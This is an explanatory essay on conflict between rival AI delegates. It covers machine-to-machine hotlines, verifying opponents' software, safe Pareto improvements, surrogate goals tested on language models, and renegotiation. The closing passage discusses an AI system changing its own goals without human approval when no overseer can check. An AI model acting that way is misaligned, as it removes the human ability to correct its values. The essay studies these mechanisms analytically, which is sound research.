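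In a conflict that unfolds in seconds, the only useful hotline would connect the machines. Alice's system could send Bob's a coded message saying that a drone had malfunctioned and that she had revoked its authority to fire. Bob's system might then delay retaliation for two minutes while people checked. Cryptographic signatures could stop others from forging the message, but Alice could still attack, falsely report a malfunction and gain two minutes without retaliation. Bob would be wise to give the message weight only when he could see the rest of her drones turning back, and to keep his defences running in the meantime.

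### Checking what the other side's software does

Arms control has usually relied on objects that inspectors or satellites can count, such as missiles and silos. Autonomy is mostly software, which nobody can see from outside. Even if Bob let inspectors read all his code, he could install a different version the next day. He would also be reluctant to let them read it, since they might learn how to deceive his drones. Inspecting the software also couldn't show whether the officer who approves the targets looks at them first.

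In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Megan Lamberth considered ways around this, including limits on a weapon's physical features or on behaviour that others can observe. Alice can see how many drones Bob keeps near the border and whether they cross it, and she can estimate a drone's range from its size. Captured weapons also give evidence, such as the missing antennas on the drones in Zaporizhzhia.

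Records could help settle disputes after an incident. Bob's system could log every order and approval, compute a short digital fingerprint of the log each hour and send Alice only the fingerprint, which doesn't reveal the log's contents. If a ferry sinks, Bob can show the log to a neutral investigator, who recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the one Alice received. A match proves that nobody altered the log after the incident. It doesn't prove that the original entries were true, or that Bob's officer considered each order before approving it.

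How much checking an agreement needs depends on what a cheat would gain. In the delegation game, with a prize for speed of 3 and an accident loss of 2, Bob gains 1 by secretly delegating while Alice keeps people in charge. If she catches him and delegates too, he ends up with −4. He does better to keep his promise if the chance that she catches him is above

gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + loss if caught)

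which here is one in five. If the prize were 38, his gain would be 36 and she would need to catch him nine times out of ten. No inspection of software is likely to be that good.

If Bob agrees not to delegate a decision to a machine, and delegating would leave him worse off even if Alice never found out, she doesn't need inspections to hold him to the agreement. An agreement to keep nuclear launches under human control may come close to meeting this condition. Leaders have their own reasons not to automate launches, since a false alarm could lead to their country's destruction, and a fault or a hacker could take the decision from them. Automating launches in secret would also deter nobody, because a threat deters only those who know about it.

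The exception is a leader who expects to be killed in a first strike and wants to be sure of revenge. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand and kept quiet about it for this reason. Alice can reduce Bob's temptation to build such a system, without inspecting anything, by leaving his leadership and his means of retaliation alone.

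## Limits on what is fought over and what can be threatened

Circuit breakers and reserved decisions protect people by slowing delegates down or limiting what delegates can decide. Other limits let delegates compete at full speed but reduce what their principals can lose. If Bob's delegate can win customers from Alice but can't cut off her water, she can miss most of the contest without disaster.

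### Safe areas and binding commitments

Rivals could agree to compete in safe areas. Christiano suggested, for example, that states compete on "being a great place to live" instead of fighting wars. Alice and Bob could let their delegates compete for residents by offering better schools and lower taxes. The loser would have fewer taxpayers, but the islanders would benefit whoever won.

Whoever is strongest in the forbidden areas gives up the most under such an agreement. If Bob has better drones and Alice has better schools, Bob will want something in return for giving up force. The agreement also has to cover methods, since a delegate could attract residents by making them afraid of the other side.

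Christiano also favoured restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible, to stop people from locking in bad views. Such commitments can also start fights. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Because each system needs time to verify what the other has done, both may make the commitment before either notices that the demands are incompatible.

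Conditional demands don't easily solve this. If Alice's delegate promises to drop its demand whenever Bob's delegate makes an incompatible one, Bob's delegate has a strong incentive to make one. A waiting period might help, because the delegates would discover the clash while they could still change their demands. Banning all binding commitments would go too far, since rivals also need them to make promises the other side can rely on.

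### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

An early agreement would spare Alice and Bob from bargaining after one of them has become far stronger. Suppose the island is worth 100 and each has an even chance of ending up in control. Each values a share by its square root, so the first few fields matter more than the last few. If the winner takes everything, each has an expected value of 5, the average of 10 and 0. If they agree that the winner will leave the loser 30, each expects about 6.9, so both should sign. Once Bob knows he has won, the same agreement would cut his value from 10 to 8.4, so he has no selfish reason to accept it.

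Christiano suggested minimal agreements, because negotiating a detailed one in a hurry would sacrifice the slow thinking he wanted to protect. Alice and Bob could promise not to look at the results of the competition until they had reached a better agreement. Or they could promise that the winner would later divide the resources according to an accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing the result. In a stranger version, a winner with very advanced technology simulates the loser as if the loser had won. If neither negotiator can tell whether they are the real winner or a simulated one, both have reason to be generous. Christiano called these approaches "pretty weird".

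Alice would find it hard to stay ignorant on a small island, where she would notice Bob's drones above her house. To stay ignorant, she would also have to stop supervising her own delegate, because she would learn from its reports who was winning.

### Property rights and their enforcement

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more familiar limit, respect for property. He compares living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer, so she cares more about whether the inhabitants respect her property than whether they share her values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that modest savings and secure property rights could protect people's descendants even if others became much richer. For example, $1,000 earning 5% a year grows to about $131,500 in a century. Richer rivals could still outbid them for scarce things such as houses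 with sea views.

Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2* argues that enforcing contracts between generations is easier and safer than trying to prove that no future AI system will have harmful values. A reader objected that property is a social and political convention. If Bob's delegate becomes stronger than every court and police force on the island, Alice's title to her house protects her only if something else makes the delegate respect it.

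Hanson hopes that machines will use the same law among themselves as they use with people. Breaking it could then endanger their own property. But a powerful group can follow a law among its members and deny its protection to outsiders, as European settlers often did when they took land from indigenous peoples.

Property rights also have to specify who owns what. Christiano doubted that people could understand space settlement well enough to divide up space directly. He thought they might instead agree on a decision process flexible enough to deal with surprises.

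### Changing the game that delegates play

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for changes that are guaranteed to be Pareto improvements even when the principals can't predict what their delegates will do.

In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Alice and Bob stand in for the countries, and each delegate can demand the desert or yield it, and can raise an army or not. Each cell lists Alice's payoff first.

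| | Bob demands, army | Bob yields, army | Bob demands, no army | Bob yields, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Alice yields, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Alice demands, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Alice yields, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by raising an army whatever the other does, so both delegates arm. Their next move is harder to predict because each one's best choice depends on the other's. Alice's delegate does better by demanding if Bob yields (2 instead of 1), but by yielding if he demands (0 instead of −3). Even two highly capable delegates could each expect the other to yield, so both demand and they go to war.

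A simple deal may be impossible if Alice and Bob each expect the other to yield, because each then expects to get 2 and no outcome gives both of them 2.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution, both principals forbid armies and tell their delegates to treat an unarmed clash as if it were as bad as war. The delegates then face the same choice as before, but a clash does no harm.

| Delegates' choices | Result with armies | Value the delegates use without armies | Real result without armies |
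|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice's demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob's demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the delegates would have gone to war, each principal gains 4. Otherwise nothing changes. For example, if each delegate makes a demand with probability one quarter, the chance of war in the original game is one in 16 and each principal's expected payoff is 0.75. In the new game, each principal's expected payoff is 1.

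The guarantee assumes that delegates never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play strategically identical games the same way. Two games are strategically identical if they differ only in the names of the options and the scale on which each player measures payoffs.

The second assumption is reasonable for a delegate that considers only payoffs, but riskier for a language model, whose choices can change with the wording of a scenario. If Bob's delegate correctly treated a clash as harmless and always demanded, while Alice's delegate still treated it as being as bad as a war and yielded, Alice would get 0, and she might have done better in the original game.

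Each side's instruction must also depend on the other's. If Alice gave up her army unconditionally, Bob could raise one and leave her with −5. Her instruction must therefore be to play the new game if Bob's instruction matches hers, and otherwise to demand with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that neither side gains by departing from such a pair of instructions, provided the original game would have given each side at least the lowest payoff the other could hold it to.

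Some improvements require only one side to make a commitment. In another of their examples, one robot can steal from a shared resource and the other can spend effort guarding it. If the first robot's owner reliably stops it from stealing, the second can stop guarding. But the first owner must also adjust her robot's goals so that the change doesn't give her an advantage in their other dealings. A rival may retaliate against a commitment that seems unfair, just as people in experiments often reject a small share of a sum of money even though rejecting it leaves both players with nothing.

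Bets with outsiders could extend the method. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers a game in which a clash leaves each side with −9, while every other outcome gives them 6 in total. The two sides can agree that if their delegates choose a clash, they will carry out a harmless outcome instead and pay 24 to an outside investor. Each side still ends up with −9, but the investor pays them in advance for the chance of collecting. If the investor thinks each delegate has a one-in-six chance of choosing to clash, he should pay up to two thirds of a point, which the two sides can share. This replaces destruction with a debt, but it works only if money can cover the losses and somebody can make the rivals pay.

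### Harmless things to threaten

A surrogate goal applies a similar idea to threats. Alice gives her delegate a goal of preventing something harmless, so that Bob threatens to cause that instead of threatening to harm people. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann first published it in 2017. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, the harmless thing is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres are so rare that the goal of preventing them wouldn't interfere with a delegate's ordinary work.

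Suppose Bob wants Alice's harbour, which is worth 30 to each of them. He threatens to shell her village, which would harm her by 100 and him by 10. Her delegate gives in to such threats 60% of the time, and Bob always carries out a threat it refuses. Alice now makes her delegate respond the same way if Bob threatens to sink his own empty barge, worth 9.

| | Bob threatens the village | Bob threatens his own barge |
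|---|---|---|
| Alice's expected loss | 58 | 18 |
| Bob's expected gain | 14 | 14.4 |

Bob does slightly better by threatening the barge instead of the village, so the village is safe. But Alice is just as likely to lose the harbour. Baumann stresses that a surrogate goal removes the harm from carried-out threats, but that a victim who gives in still loses whatever they give up.

Bob must gain at least as much from threatening the barge as he did from threatening the village, or he has no reason to switch. He must also believe that Alice's delegate really cares about the barge. If he thinks it is bluffing, he will go on threatening the village. A delegate that never gave in to threats might protect Alice better if it worked, but Bob could punish her for adopting it by harming the village.

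Matching the two threats is difficult when Alice doesn't know Bob's costs. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines this problem mathematically. If shelling would cost Bob 50, perhaps because his neighbours would cut off trade, he expects to lose 2 by threatening the village, so he makes no threat. Offering him a barge worth 9 would then give him a profitable threat. But if Alice insists on a barge worth 49, a Bob who can shell the village for 10 will ignore it, so no single barge suits both cases.

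Some evidence suggests that AI systems can follow such instructions. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested older language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or face damaging rumours. In the harmless version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The models were supposed to give in to both threats equally often.

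Simply telling a model to do this worked poorly. Further training worked much better, and so did a method that used three separate prompts: one to check whether the threat was harmless, a second to translate it into the ordinary threat, and a third to get a response to the translation. The third prompt did not reveal that the original threat was harmless, so the model responding to it had no reason to treat the threat less seriously.

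The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The researchers tested whether models tried to prevent money from burning when nobody had made a threat. The method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% after further training. But the models could only give in or refuse, while a real delegate might hide the villagers, call an ally or prepare a counterattack. It is unclear what the matching response to a threatened barge would be in those cases.

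### Whether rivals would adopt these changes

Rivals must be able to check each other's instructions, which is hard when the instructions are software. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest contracts written as publicly visible computer programs, and *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that rivals can verify afterwards. However, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that publicly visible programs can also make aggressive commitments more believable, and therefore more attractive.

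Even with perfect checking, Alice and Bob may disagree about which improvement to choose. In the desert game, they could replace war with an equal split (1 each) or with a lottery that gives Alice 1.5 on average and Bob 0.5. Both are far better than −3, but Alice prefers the lottery and Bob prefers the split. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random games at each of seven sizes. Allowing payments between players made improvements substantially more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one, because payments let each side try to claim more of the gain.

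Making conflict less damaging can also encourage people to risk it. If Alice knows a clash will do no damage, she may tell her delegate to demand more than she otherwise would. Bob will then refuse the arrangement unless he can confirm that her demands don't depend on whether he joins it.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) present a method called renegotiation, which leaves both sides' demands unchanged but adds a milder fallback if the demands clash. They found conditions under which rational players would each choose to take part. Suppose Alice demands 50% of the fishing grounds, while Bob demands 80% and threatens to mine the harbour. Alice would keep 20% if she gave in completely, and Bob would keep 50% if he did. Renegotiation guarantees each of them at least that much, even if the remaining 30% goes to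 waste.

Alice can offer this without encouraging Bob to cause a clash, as long as her fallback is no better for him than giving in. Another possible fallback is to simulate the war and honour the result, which the Center on Long-Term Risk compares to settling a battle by single combat.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The players must commit at the same time, each must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, and they must not expect rivals who refuse to take part to bargain harder against those who do. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats all three as open problems. It also warns that surrogate goals may work only if rivals adopt them before making other commitments, so adopting them during a crisis may be too late.

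### What an operator gains if she can't follow the conflict

These limits require less of Alice during a conflict than supervision does. In the desert game, she needs to understand one rule change beforehand, instead of thousands of moves at machine speed. An outside mediator might even choose the change. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer show that someone choosing a game for others can sometimes tell which game is better without predicting how they will play.

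But the guarantee covers only the options she and Bob have considered. An agreement to raise no army does little if Bob's delegate hires someone else's army, and it wouldn't have covered his offer to buy the islanders' votes. Surrogate goals also don't prevent accidents, because a faulty drone can sink a ferry without anyone making a threat. Keeping armed drones off the island would make such accidents less likely.

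If Alice can overrule her delegate, Bob could also bypass it and make his threat against the village directly to her. Baumann notes that people find it hard to change their own goals deliberately, so Alice will still care far more about the village than about a barge. She is best protected when Bob knows that she can't intervene, but then she can't correct the delegate's mistakes.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar conflict between safety rules. Developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody able to approve it. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach a human. The system could then adopt one, but it would be changing its own goals when nobody could check the change.
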